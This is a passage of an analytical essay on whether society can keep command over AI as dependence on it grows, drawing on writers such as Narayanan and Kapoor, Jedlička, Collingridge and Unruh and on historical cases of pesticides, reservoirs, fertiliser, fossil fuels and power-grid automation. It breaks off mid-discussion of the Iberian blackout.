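The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of ordinary correction to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

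Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology affects society in stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and adapt how they work to suit them. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans still has to test it, retrain staff, decide who is liable for errors and satisfy a regulator. The main effects of an invention can therefore come years after it, and people can learn from the first adopters' mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

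A single new model is poor evidence for or against these views. After many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as normal technology surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this reaction strange and suggested that readers who changed their minds over one product had not understood the thesis.

Slow diffusion gives people time, but they may not use it. The Dutch drained their peat slowly and still ended up unable to do without their pumps. A technology can also be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be extremely hard to give up. No modern city could manage without electricity, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people still command the electricity supply, and that command is what they are defending. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*,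 finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that he calls it boring, but ordinary adoption can still lead to dependence, as it did with cars.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added some conditions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments must either invest heavily in resilience (many separate defences across society) or resort later to harsher, less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading. That brings them close to the writers who think timing is decisive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Even then, he argues, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

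Narayanan also sees a danger of lock-in. AI companies used to sell mainly models, which a customer could swap for a rival's fairly easily. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe the companies' current move into products built on top of those models, which could tie customers to one supplier and reduce competition. A customer could still leave, but it might have to rebuild much of its daily work. Leaving would then become harder during the same slow years that are supposed to allow time for correction.

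Whether there is enough time also depends on what people have to do in it. A few decades are probably enough if control requires only better management and regulation, but if it requires a scientific discovery, nobody can promise one by a given date. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that AI may be very different from earlier technologies and that progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is urgent.

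### Conflict as a brake

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences uses sociology to challenge the ratchet argument. His August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two accounts of slow loss of control, *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds plenty of feedback in both, but all of it is reinforcing, so problems in one part of society worsen problems in another while people watch without intervening. In his view, both accounts leave out most of what happens when technology disrupts people's lives.

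People sometimes react to what they believe a technology will do before it has done anything. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues, fear of advanced AI could cause a sharp break in society before advanced AI exists, and could redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity". People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom also tend to fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

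He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's examples include strikes by American screenwriters for rules on AI, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage AI training by planting bad data. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier workers were. He also thinks loss of control is unlikely to proceed at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese government can restrict AI directly.

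Jedlička is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does consider revolt but assumes, as he notes, that AI-assisted security forces would suppress it. They therefore disagree about whether people would rebel before or after such forces existed. Some of his own mechanisms would also speed up the ratchet. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend AI because their jobs and incomes depend on it. Others may grow attached to AI companions. As AI spreads, both its supporters and its opponents could multiply.

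His critique therefore depends on whether opponents gain power before the exit cost becomes too high. Suppose leaving an AI system would cost a country 10 today, the cost grows by 20% a year, and voters would accept a cost of up to 30. Opponents then have about six years to win power. If they need five, they can still get the country out, but if they need eight, the cost will have reached 43. A disaster that doubled the cost voters would accept would give them nearly four more years, while halving the cost's growth rate to 10% would give them more than five. If the cost really grows like this, slowing its growth can help more than doubling what voters would accept.

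The historical evidence is mixed. The Luddites acted while Britain could still have done without power looms, and they lost anyway. Jedlička acknowledges that the damage fossil fuels do to the climate became clear only after societies had come to rely on them heavily. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in charge for decades, and that societies have often corrected themselves in the past but may not manage it with AI. He leaves open when opposition would come, and allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out.

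People have already slowed the construction of data centres by opposing them. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* reports that the governor of New York signed the first statewide moratorium in the United States on permits for new large data centres, while regulators take up to a year to write stricter standards. The article opposes the backlash and warns that it could make the country lose the AI race. New York acted while much of the system was still under construction, when refusing is easiest. But the moratorium does not reduce people's use of existing data centres, and companies can build in another state or country. Voters can therefore slow the system in one place, but they still cannot command it.

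### Hughes and technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought both sides in this argument were partly right, but about systems of different ages. He argued in his essay *Technological Momentum* (1994) that society shapes a young technical system more than the system shapes society, and that this reverses as the system grows. An old system has factories, trained engineers, laws and investors attached to it, and these tend to keep it moving in the same direction. Hughes called this tendency technological momentum.

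One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War, its engineers learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure, and the war greatly expanded the business. Afterwards, the company had more skilled people and costly equipment than it could keep busy, so it applied the same methods to methanol, then to making petrol from coal. But the synthetic petrol could not compete once oil became cheap. In 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, made a contract under which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for its petrol. Most accounts of a ratchet begin with a need, but in this case the company already had the technology and was looking for a use for it.

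Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible. After the oil embargo of 1973, American drivers bought smaller imported cars, which put pressure on Detroit's manufacturers. Meanwhile, environmentalists won laws on pollution and fuel economy that the manufacturers had opposed. Detroit began to make cleaner and smaller cars. Hughes concluded that people can redirect a huge system if they act on many parts of it at once. But American drivers still depended on cars as much as before, so people had changed the system without showing that they could stop it.

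### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) contains the best-known statement of the timing problem. When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, it is built into so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol was one of his cases. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed leaded fuel. To remove the lead, people later had to change engines, refineries and filling stations together. They eventually succeeded, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, about a century after the first sales.

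Collingridge's response to the dilemma was that people should choose technologies they can still change later, when they know more. He thought trying to get better at prediction was hopeless. In practice, his approach means looking for mistakes, noticing them quickly, and preferring options where mistakes do little harm and are quick to fix. It also means avoiding very large projects that take many years to build.

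A city that expects to need ten units of electricity can build one large plant for 100 over ten years, or ten small ones for 12 each, one a year. If the forecast is right, the large plant saves 20. But if demand stops growing at three units and the city finds this out after three years, it has spent 36 on small plants and has what it needs. With the large plant, it has spent 30 on an unfinished building and must still pay 36 for three small plants, so it is 30 worse off. On these numbers, the small plants have the lower expected cost if the chance of the forecast being wrong in this way is above 40%.

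Liebowitz and Margolis excuse mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, but they don't address how to prepare for them. Collingridge expects many such mistakes and wants people to spend a little in advance so that they can undo them cheaply. However, a firm that keeps a second supplier, or staff who can do the work by hand, has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Ellul would say that the careful firm loses to that rival. A regulator could make every firm bear the same cost, but only within its own territory.

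### AI in American infrastructure

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies this reasoning to AI in critical infrastructure in the United States. It reports that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. The failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off a city's water or power, whereas the failure of a bank's AI model might give a customer a needless fraud alert.

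AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, which could make recovery harder. If grid operators came to need AI to restore power after a blackout, and the AI ran in data centres that had lost power, neither the grid nor the AI could restart without the other. Backup generators would help for a while. A fallback, meaning a tested way to do the job when the main system is unavailable, would also help. For example, operators who have practised restarting the grid without AI could do so in a blackout.

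Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would increase reliance on it and leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They also worry about concentration. In a 2024 paper, they warned that a few giant cloud companies had become a common point of failure, and they cite several large outages since then as confirmation. Hundreds of billions of dollars in expected AI investment are now going to a similarly small number of firms.

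Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, which supports the claim that adding protection late is expensive. But those utilities have mostly kept the power on for three decades, so late correction can still work.

They propose remedies drawn from experience with earlier digital systems. They want infrastructure operators, technology companies and governments to apply established resilience standards and practices to AI now, before changes become too costly or impractical. They argue that the investment boom provides enough money and enthusiasm to absorb the extra cost. They do not ask anyone to give up AI in infrastructure.

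Their picture of rapid adoption seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change over decades. Both could be right if organisations install AI quickly but take a long time to reorganise around it. In that case, the time to add fallbacks would be the period after an organisation installs a system and before it can no longer do without it. That period could be much shorter in a control room than in the whole economy.

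### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on five points. Few of these writers discuss all five, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Disputed point | Dependence ends in loss of command | Ordinary correction works | Timing and design decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What past infrastructure shows | Each solution creates a need for the next | People usually replace what harms them, or keep it because it is worth the cost | Old systems resist change, but people have redirected some of them |
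| Whether each pressure forces delegation | Competition punishes anyone who refuses | Adoption is slow, and people can refuse or bargain | People can refuse while they still have alternatives |
| Whether the pressures combine | Trouble in one area spreads to the others | Conflict and institutions in one area restrain the others | They combine where systems rely on one another |
| Whether skills return | Too slowly to help | Yes, once employers need them and pay for them | Yes, if some people keep practising |
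| Whether exit works | Rarely, except through collapse | Yes, when it is worth the cost | Yes, if people prepare for it |

The record of past infrastructure is biased. Societies that failed to correct a ruinous mistake may have left few records, which would make correction look more reliable than it was. Writers who collect examples of ratchets, where dependence is hard to reverse, make correction look less reliable than it was when they pick systems that people still use and leave out those that people abandoned.

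RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) describes how states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running when 24 million Americans lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic. COBOL is an old programming language that few people still learn, though many government systems run on it. Either side could cite this example. The states found the skills they needed in time, but only because people who had learned COBOL decades earlier were still alive and willing to help. RAND therefore proposes paying for training places and keeping a reserve of workers who drill regularly.

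RAND also warns against assuming that a skill has become useless. A false prediction that people will depend on AI could help bring about that dependence. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. If the schools had followed his advice, hospitals might now be short of radiologists and have to rely more on AI, whether or not it was good enough.

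Exit is the hardest point to judge, because people often leave a system only once a good substitute is ready. A fair test would examine how much they had depended on the old system, what they gave up to leave, and whether they came to depend just as heavily on its replacement.

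## Pesticides, dams, fertiliser and fossil fuels as historical tests

Pesticides, dams, synthetic fertiliser and fossil fuels each solved an urgent problem, and people then built farms, cities and economies around them. All four are now hard to give up, but for different reasons, and people have kept much more command over some than over others.

### The pesticide treadmill

Many insecticides kill the spiders, wasps and beetles that eat a pest along with the pest itself, so the pest can come back in greater numbers. Other insects that had been too rare to matter may multiply once their natural enemies are gone. The farmer then has to spray again, sometimes against insects that became pests only because of the first spray.

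Spraying also favours insects that can survive it. Suppose a field holds a million insects, 100 of them resistant, and each spray kills 99% of the rest. The first spray leaves about 10,000 ordinary insects and the 100 resistant ones. If the population recovers to a million in the same proportions, about 10,000 are resistant. After a second spray and another recovery, about half are resistant, so the third spray leaves about half a million insects alive. Resistance usually takes longer to develop, because unsprayed insects fly in and breed with the survivors. When it appears, farmers tend to respond by spraying more or buying a new chemical, which starts the process again. Researchers call this cycle the pesticide treadmill. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) reported that many major pests had become resistant and that pesticides often caused or worsened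 pest problems.

The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton buds, entered the United States at Brownsville, Texas, in 1892, according to *Insect and Mite Pest Management in the Southwest* by Leser, Karner and colleagues. After the Second World War, cotton growers attacked it with new synthetic insecticides, which also killed the insects that had kept down the numbers of two caterpillars, the bollworm and the tobacco budworm. By about 1970, tobacco budworms in parts of southern Texas and north-eastern Mexico could survive every insecticide on sale, and many Mexican growers stopped growing cotton.

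The main alternative to chemical control is integrated pest management. Farmers count the insects in their fields, protect the insects' natural enemies, rotate crops, and spray only when they expect the damage to cost more than the spray. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemicals have remained dominant, and *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (Wolff and Recke, 2000) develops the argument. A company can sell the same chemical in many countries, but somebody has to work out integrated pest management separately for each crop and region. There are exceptions, such as a parasite of the woolly apple aphid that worked in more than 25 countries. Research on chemical control had also cost about five times as much as research on biological control.

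A farm also cannot easily stop spraying while its neighbours continue, because their insecticides kill the natural enemies of pests on its land too. Suppose a farmer earns 100 by spraying. If she stops, she earns 70 when all her neighbours spray, 130 when none of them do, and amounts in between in proportion. Everyone would be 30 better off if they all stopped, but stopping pays for her only once more than half of her neighbours have stopped. If resistance cuts the income from spraying to 85, it pays once just over a quarter have. Growers can therefore find it easier to leave the treadmill as the chemicals fail, because fewer of them need to stop together.

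Many of the growers who changed did so after the chemicals had failed. In *Controlling Cotton's Insect Pests* (1982), Adkisson and colleagues described a new system in Texas, based on cotton that ripens early. Growers planted it at about the same time and destroyed the stalks soon after harvest, so that fewer weevils survived the winter. Elsewhere, growers worked together to eradicate the boll weevil from the South and the pink bollworm from California. Choices' *Are community based approaches to manage herbicide resistance wisdom or folly* reports that these campaigns saved farmers money in the long run but took considerable time and investment. But a voluntary programme that Florida's citrus growers set up in 2010 against citrus greening, a disease that insects spread, failed. *When does voluntary coordination work?* suggests that growers needed a better idea of how likely enough others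 were to join.

Arizona's cotton growers used new products to cut their spraying by well over half. They plant Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to make a protein that kills caterpillars, and they use insecticides that kill whiteflies or plant bugs but spare the predators. Ellsworth (2023), in *Cotton Insect Control Trends*, calls their system "entirely dependent on these technologies". The growers still need companies to supply products that the pests cannot yet resist.

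It is less clear whether this is a mistake. Wolff and Recke assume that integrated pest management is better for farmers and for society. Where it isn't better, a farmer who sprays has made a reasonable choice, although she may still need a stronger chemical in ten years.

She may also know less about her own fields by then. A global assessment of agriculture published by Weltagrarbericht links reliance on pesticides to farmers losing knowledge of crops and insects, which leaves them less able to interpret what they see and find their own solutions. Governments have kept more command because they can ban a chemical, as the United States did for most uses of DDT in 1972, though nobody can command insects to stop becoming resistant.

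### Levees and reservoirs

Resistance makes the treadmill partly biological. With levees and reservoirs, the extra need comes almost entirely from people.

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops small floods, so people build on that land, and a flood large enough to break the levee then does more damage than it would have before. The American geographer Gilbert White described this pattern, now called the levee effect, in the 1940s. Suppose 100 houses stand where a flood destroys everything in one year out of ten, an average loss of 10 houses a year. A levee reduces the chance to one year in a hundred, and the average loss falls to 1. If 2,000 houses are eventually built behind the levee, the average loss rises to 20 a year, twice what it was at the start, and a single flood destroys all 2,000. The levee may still have been a good investment, because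 the extra houses benefit the people who live in them. But the town now needs the levee far more than before and has good reason to build it higher.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where engineers built a levee on only one bank in the 1960s and maintained only parts of it. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared two urban and two rural areas with different levels of protection. Population density had risen most where protection was best. Death rates in the 2017 flood were lower where protection was weaker, and this may be because people who expect floods prepare for them better. Four areas are a very small sample, though, and governments tend to protect places that are already growing, so the levee may not explain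 the rise in density.

The hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues made a similar argument about drought in *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects* (2018). They describe two processes. In the supply-demand cycle, a new reservoir makes water plentiful, people use more of it, and the next shortage leads to demands for another reservoir. In the reservoir effect, people rely on stored water so much that they stop preparing for drought, so a drought does more harm if it lasts until the stored water runs out.

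A made-up example shows how the two combine. A town uses 10 units of water a month, and in a drought its river supplies only 6. The town is short of 4 units, or 40%, and copes with wells and hardy crops. It then builds a reservoir that holds 48 units, enough to cover the gap for 12 months. Over the next few decades the wells fall into disrepair and monthly consumption doubles to 20 units. The gap in a drought is now 14 units, so the reservoir runs dry in less than three and a half months, leaving the town short of 70% of its water. In *Conceptualizing socio-hydrological drought processes* (2016), Kuil and colleagues got a comparable result from a model of the ancient Maya. Reservoirs helped the simulated population through short droughts and allowed it to grow, but the population could fall further when the reservoirs ran dry. The model shows only that this could have happened to the Maya.

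In *Coevolution in water resource development*, Kallis (2010) traces the supply-demand cycle in Athens. The city completed a dam at Marathon in 1929, began pumping from Lake Yliki in the late 1950s, and brought water from a much larger reservoir on the Mornos river around 1980. Consumption kept rising. A severe drought around 1990 nearly emptied the reservoirs, and the authorities then extended the system to another river, the Evinos.

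That sequence does not prove that the reservoirs caused the extra demand. Athens was also growing quickly and getting richer, which raises water use anywhere, and engineers build reservoirs partly because they expect growth. Worldwide, people took roughly seven times as much water from rivers, lakes and the ground around 2010 as in 1900, while the population grew a little more than fourfold. Much of the difference went to irrigation, which often depends on dams, so some of it could not have happened without them. To show that reservoirs also cause demand to grow, researchers would have to compare cities that were growing at the same rate, only some of which built reservoirs. The evidence so far supports the claim that reservoirs allow demand to grow, but is much weaker on how much growth they cause.

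Demand for water can also fall. According to the US Geological Survey, total water withdrawals in the United States dropped by about a quarter between 1980 and 2015 while the population grew by about 40%, partly because power stations needed less water for cooling. Athens sharply reduced its consumption during the drought by raising prices and restricting use. Melbourne completed a huge reservoir in the 1980s to protect itself against drought, but during a later drought that lasted more than a decade, residents still cut water use per person by nearly half. The state responded to the same drought by also ordering the next solution, a large desalination plant.

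In all these places, public authorities could still open a sluice, change a price or ban lawn sprinklers. For the most part, they had lost only the option of doing without the reservoir or levee, as the Dutch had with their pumps.

### Synthetic nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but they cannot directly use the nitrogen gas in the air. Farmers used to supply nitrogen with manure and by growing beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that capture it. Later they also used imported bird droppings and Chilean minerals. In 1913, BASF began turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia, using a high-pressure process that Fritz Haber had discovered and Carl Bosch had scaled up. Most of the world's ammonia now goes into fertiliser.

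*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that this nitrogen fed 48% of humanity. The estimate compares the world's harvest with what farms would have produced without synthetic nitrogen. Researchers can measure the difference in field trials by leaving some plots without nitrogen for years and comparing yields. They then calculate how many people the smaller harvest could have fed. An average hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If the figure had stayed at 1.9, the same land would have supported 56% fewer people. Better seeds, irrigation and pest control account for some of that gain, so the share of people who depend on synthetic nitrogen must be below 56%.

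The energy and food researcher Vaclav Smil put the figure at about 40% for the late 1990s. One way to reach a figure of this size is to trace the nitrogen. If factories supply half of the nitrogen in the world's crops, and those crops provide 80% of the protein people eat, directly or as animal feed, then factories supply the nitrogen for 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the protein people eat. The 20% that doesn't come from crops comes from fish and from animals that graze on unfertilised land.

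Neither figure forecasts how many people would starve if the factories closed. People could eat more of the grain they now feed to animals, and farmers could waste less fertiliser, since crops take up only about half the nitrogen that farmers apply. But a sudden stop would do the most harm in countries where people already eat little meat. The estimates also assume that people would have farmed much as they do now. Even so, it is hard to find another industrial process that so many lives depend on.

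Giving up synthetic fertiliser also became harder because farming adapted to it. Breeders produced short-stemmed wheat and rice that can carry heavy, well-fertilised ears without falling over. Many farms gave up clover and livestock and now grow only grain, so they no longer have a supply of manure. The world's population also grew from fewer than two billion to more than eight billion. Medicine and clean water also contributed to that growth, but most of the additional people could not have eaten without fertiliser.

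The need for nitrogen does not have to keep growing, however. Denmark roughly halved its nitrogen surplus (what farmers put on the land minus what leaves it in crops and animals) after the mid-1980s. Dalgaard and colleagues (2014), in *Policies for agricultural nitrogen management*, credit a series of government plans and find that total farm output held up. The Danes still depend on synthetic nitrogen, but they controlled its use quite precisely.

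People also command the factories. When the price of natural gas soared in 2022, European producers shut down a large part of their ammonia capacity within weeks, and they restarted plants when gas became cheaper. The companies made those decisions, though, and farmers in poor importing countries could only pay the higher price or use less fertiliser. Governments can go further. Sri Lanka's banned synthetic fertiliser in 2021, but soon had to retreat. Dependence on nitrogen fertiliser may be the deepest of the four cases, yet people have lost little command over the process itself. This dependence is also one reason why fossil fuels are hard to give up, because most ammonia plants get their hydrogen from natural gas or coal.

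### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" for the way industrial economies have become tied to fossil fuels. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), he argues that explaining it requires considering machines and institutions together. He calls the combination a techno-institutional complex, meaning a large technical system and the public and private bodies that govern its spread and use.

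Electricity is his main example. A government approves new power stations, and as the system grows, power becomes cheaper and more reliable. More households connect, and inventors design new appliances for them. Demand rises, so the regulator approves more power stations. Roads work in a similar way, except that drivers also pay fuel taxes, which governments spend on more roads.

Other institutions then grow up around the system. Universities open departments of highway engineering. Companies invest mainly from their own earnings, which supplied nearly 90% of US investment capital between 1952 and 1995, so they tend to put money back into what they already make. A regulator who could lose his job over a blackout prefers proven technology.

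The electricity loop explains why people need more and more electricity, but it does not require coal. The preference for generating electricity by burning fuel comes from the investments, rules and habits that formed around the first power stations. A country can therefore stop using coal and still depend on the grid as much as before.

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues, 2016) divides lock-in into infrastructural, institutional and behavioural types. It measures the infrastructural type by committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if people use it for its normal lifetime. About 6 gigawatts of new coal power, running 60% of the time for 40 years, would generate about 1.26 billion megawatt-hours and, at roughly 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emit a billion tonnes. One global estimate of committed emissions from power plants was 307 billion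 tonnes assuming a 40-year lifetime, but only 98 billion assuming 20 years. The commitment therefore depends heavily on when people close the plants, which they can still choose.

Early closure is expensive because an old plant's revenue only has to cover fuel and upkeep, while a new plant's must also cover construction. Suppose an old coal plant can run for 30 dollars per megawatt-hour and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each. If power from a new clean plant costs 50 dollars, replacement becomes worthwhile with a carbon tax of 20 dollars a tonne. If it costs 25, no tax is needed. Seto and colleagues report that replacing coal plants early could require up to 100 dollars a tonne, and replacing petrol cars more than 1,000. They also note that pipelines and refineries burn little fuel but lose their value without fossil fuels, which gives their owners a reason to defend the system.

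Institutional lock-in differs because people create it on purpose. Companies that profit from existing rules use the money to lobby for rules that suit them, and then earn more. Unruh cites an estimate that governments were subsidising fossil fuels by about 200 billion dollars a year in the 1990s, despite the evidence of climate change. But the same process can work against fossil fuels. In Germany, a law that guaranteed payments for renewable power attracted investors, who then lobbied to keep it. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the policy and failed, which reassured investors and made renewables grow even faster. France and Britain responded very differently to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Nuclear power rose from 25% to 75% of French electricity between 1980 and 2012, but only from 12% to 19% of British electricity.

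Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. People who always drive to work stop considering the bus. In one study, drivers who received a free bus pass for a month were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. But the wider evidence is thin. A review of 77 studies of attempts to change how people travel judged fewer than a fifth of them methodologically strong, and only half of those found that car use fell. Seto and colleagues stress that habits depend on streets, prices and what other people do, so changing the habit alone may not help much.

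Dependence on fossil fuels has weakened since then, but unevenly. According to the energy think tank Ember, low-carbon sources produced about 41% of the world's electricity in 2024, and renewables overtook coal in the first half of 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91% of the large renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. It is harder for renewables to compete with existing fossil plants, whose construction is already paid for. The International Energy Agency reports that electric cars made up more than a fifth of new car sales in 2024, but only about 4% of cars on the road.

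Fossil fuels still supply around 80% of the world's energy, much as they have for decades, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy reached a record in 2024. Committed emissions, which are those expected from existing equipment over its remaining life, have also grown. A 2010 estimate cited by Seto and colleagues was 496 billion tonnes. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong and colleagues, 2019) put the figure at 658 billion. New sales can therefore change quickly while the stock of old equipment and the need for fuel barely change.

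People still have some command over fossil fuels. A determined government can close its coal plants, as Britain did by 2024. But organised industries make this politically harder, and no single government can decide for the world. People therefore have less command over fossil fuels than over ammonia, even though governments understand both well.

### Systems that people replaced easily

The choice of these four cases is biased towards systems that people still use. Unruh lists many transitions away from established technologies, such as from whale oil to gas to electric light, or from vacuum tubes to transistors. Few people now write about the replacement of vacuum tubes. Seto and colleagues describe another transition, away from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. An international agreement prompted firms to look for substitutes, which turned out to be cheaper, and the firms then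 abandoned the old chemicals faster than the agreement required.

This selection can make lock-in look far more common than it was. Suppose 100 technologies spread widely in some century, and people got stuck with 10 and replaced the other 90. If historians write about 8 of the first group and 5 of the second, 8 of the 13 cases a reader sees, or 62%, will have ended in lock-in, when the true figure was 10%. A fairer study would start with a list of every technology in wide use in, say, 1900, and find out what happened to each.

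Unruh's own conclusion has the opposite weakness. He argues that lock-in can only delay a replacement but gives no deadline, so a system that survived for another century would not prove him wrong. Delay alone can also cause the harm, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air while people wait. The four cases show that a ratchet can happen and how it works, but they cannot show how often it happens.

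| Case | Did the solution raise the need for the next one? | Did leaving become more costly? | Did people lose the ability to direct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Yes, through resistance and the loss of natural enemies | Yes for a single farm, but less so when neighbours leave together | Partly: farmers lost knowledge, and nobody commands resistance, but governments can ban chemicals |
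| Levees and reservoirs | Often, though how much demand reservoirs cause is uncertain | Yes, as cities grew around them | Little for day-to-day control, but removing them is rarely realistic |
| Synthetic nitrogen | Partly, through population growth and new crop varieties, but some countries now use less | Yes, to an extreme degree | Little over the factories, more for farmers and countries that import |
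| Fossil fuels | Yes, for energy in general, but other sources can now meet much of the need | Yes, but falling for electricity as alternatives get cheaper | Partly: governments can act, but industries resist and no government decides for all |

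## Does energy supply push toward automation?

Countries that replace coal and gas with wind and solar power need less fuel, but they may need more automation to keep the grid running. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Siddharth Singh of the International Energy Agency (IEA) said that power systems are becoming more complex because more things run on electricity and more of the supply varies, so they need "something that is more automated" (Business Standard, *AI can help manage power sector complexity as renewables grow*, 2026). The data centres that run AI also need a lot of electricity. If people come to need AI to run the grid and a bigger grid to run AI, each need could increase the other, making the dependence hard to reverse.

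### Balancing the grid

Power lines store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations have to supply as much electricity as customers use. In a coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric station, a turbine turns a heavy rotor, and the rotors across a whole grid turn in step. In Europe they produce current that alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When a large station fails, customers keep using the same amount of power. The remaining rotors make up the shortfall with energy from their own motion, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can lose power.

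Engineers call the rotors' resistance to this change inertia. They measure it as H, the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy of motion could supply the grid's full capacity. Just after a failure, the frequency falls at this rate, where f0 is the normal frequency:

f0 × (lost power / system capacity) / (2H)

The 2 is there because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% releases about 2% of its energy.

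Suppose a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 5% of its capacity. If its inertia constant, H, is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 / 10, or 0.25 Hz a second. If H is 2 seconds, it falls by 0.625 Hz a second. Grids in continental Europe start to cut off customers automatically when the frequency reaches 49 Hz. If nothing responds first, the frequency falls that far in 4 seconds when H is 5 seconds, and in 1.6 seconds when H is 2 seconds.

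Solar panels and batteries have no rotors, and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics that let their rotors turn at a different speed from the grid. As they replace older power stations, H usually falls. But even four seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a fault and telephone a power station. Engineers have always left this job to machines, and James Watt fitted steam engines with an automatic speed control as early as 1788. Lower inertia therefore takes hardly any decisions away from people, and mostly gives the machines that already made those decisions less time to act.

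Those machines can also become faster. A battery that replaced all the lost power after half a second would limit the fall in frequency to about 0.3 Hz, even with H at 2. A grid company can instead raise H again by buying synchronous condensers, heavy machines that spin without burning fuel, so a country that chooses wind and solar power can still decide how much inertia its grid has.

### Relays, optimisers and AI

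Automated systems differ greatly in how much they leave to the machine. A protective relay disconnects a line or a generator when, for example, the voltage stays above a set level for a set time. An engineer chose the level and the time in advance, and anyone with access can look them up. Optimisation software solves a problem that people have stated, such as which power stations can meet tomorrow's demand most cheaply without overloading a line. Its answer may surprise them, but they can check it against the goal and limits they set.

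AI that chooses actions learns what to do from data or simulations. Nobody wrote a rule for each case, so it is harder to predict what the AI will do in situations its training didn't cover. People can adjust a relay by changing a number, but they may have to retrain an AI system to correct it.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes many interacting faults, most of which involved voltage.

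Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives electric current, and it varies across a grid. Operators control it through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Lines that carry little power produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise on a mild, sunny day when rooftop panels meet much of the local demand.

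In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. They reconnected 11 lines, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). But each line then carried less power, and the voltage rose.

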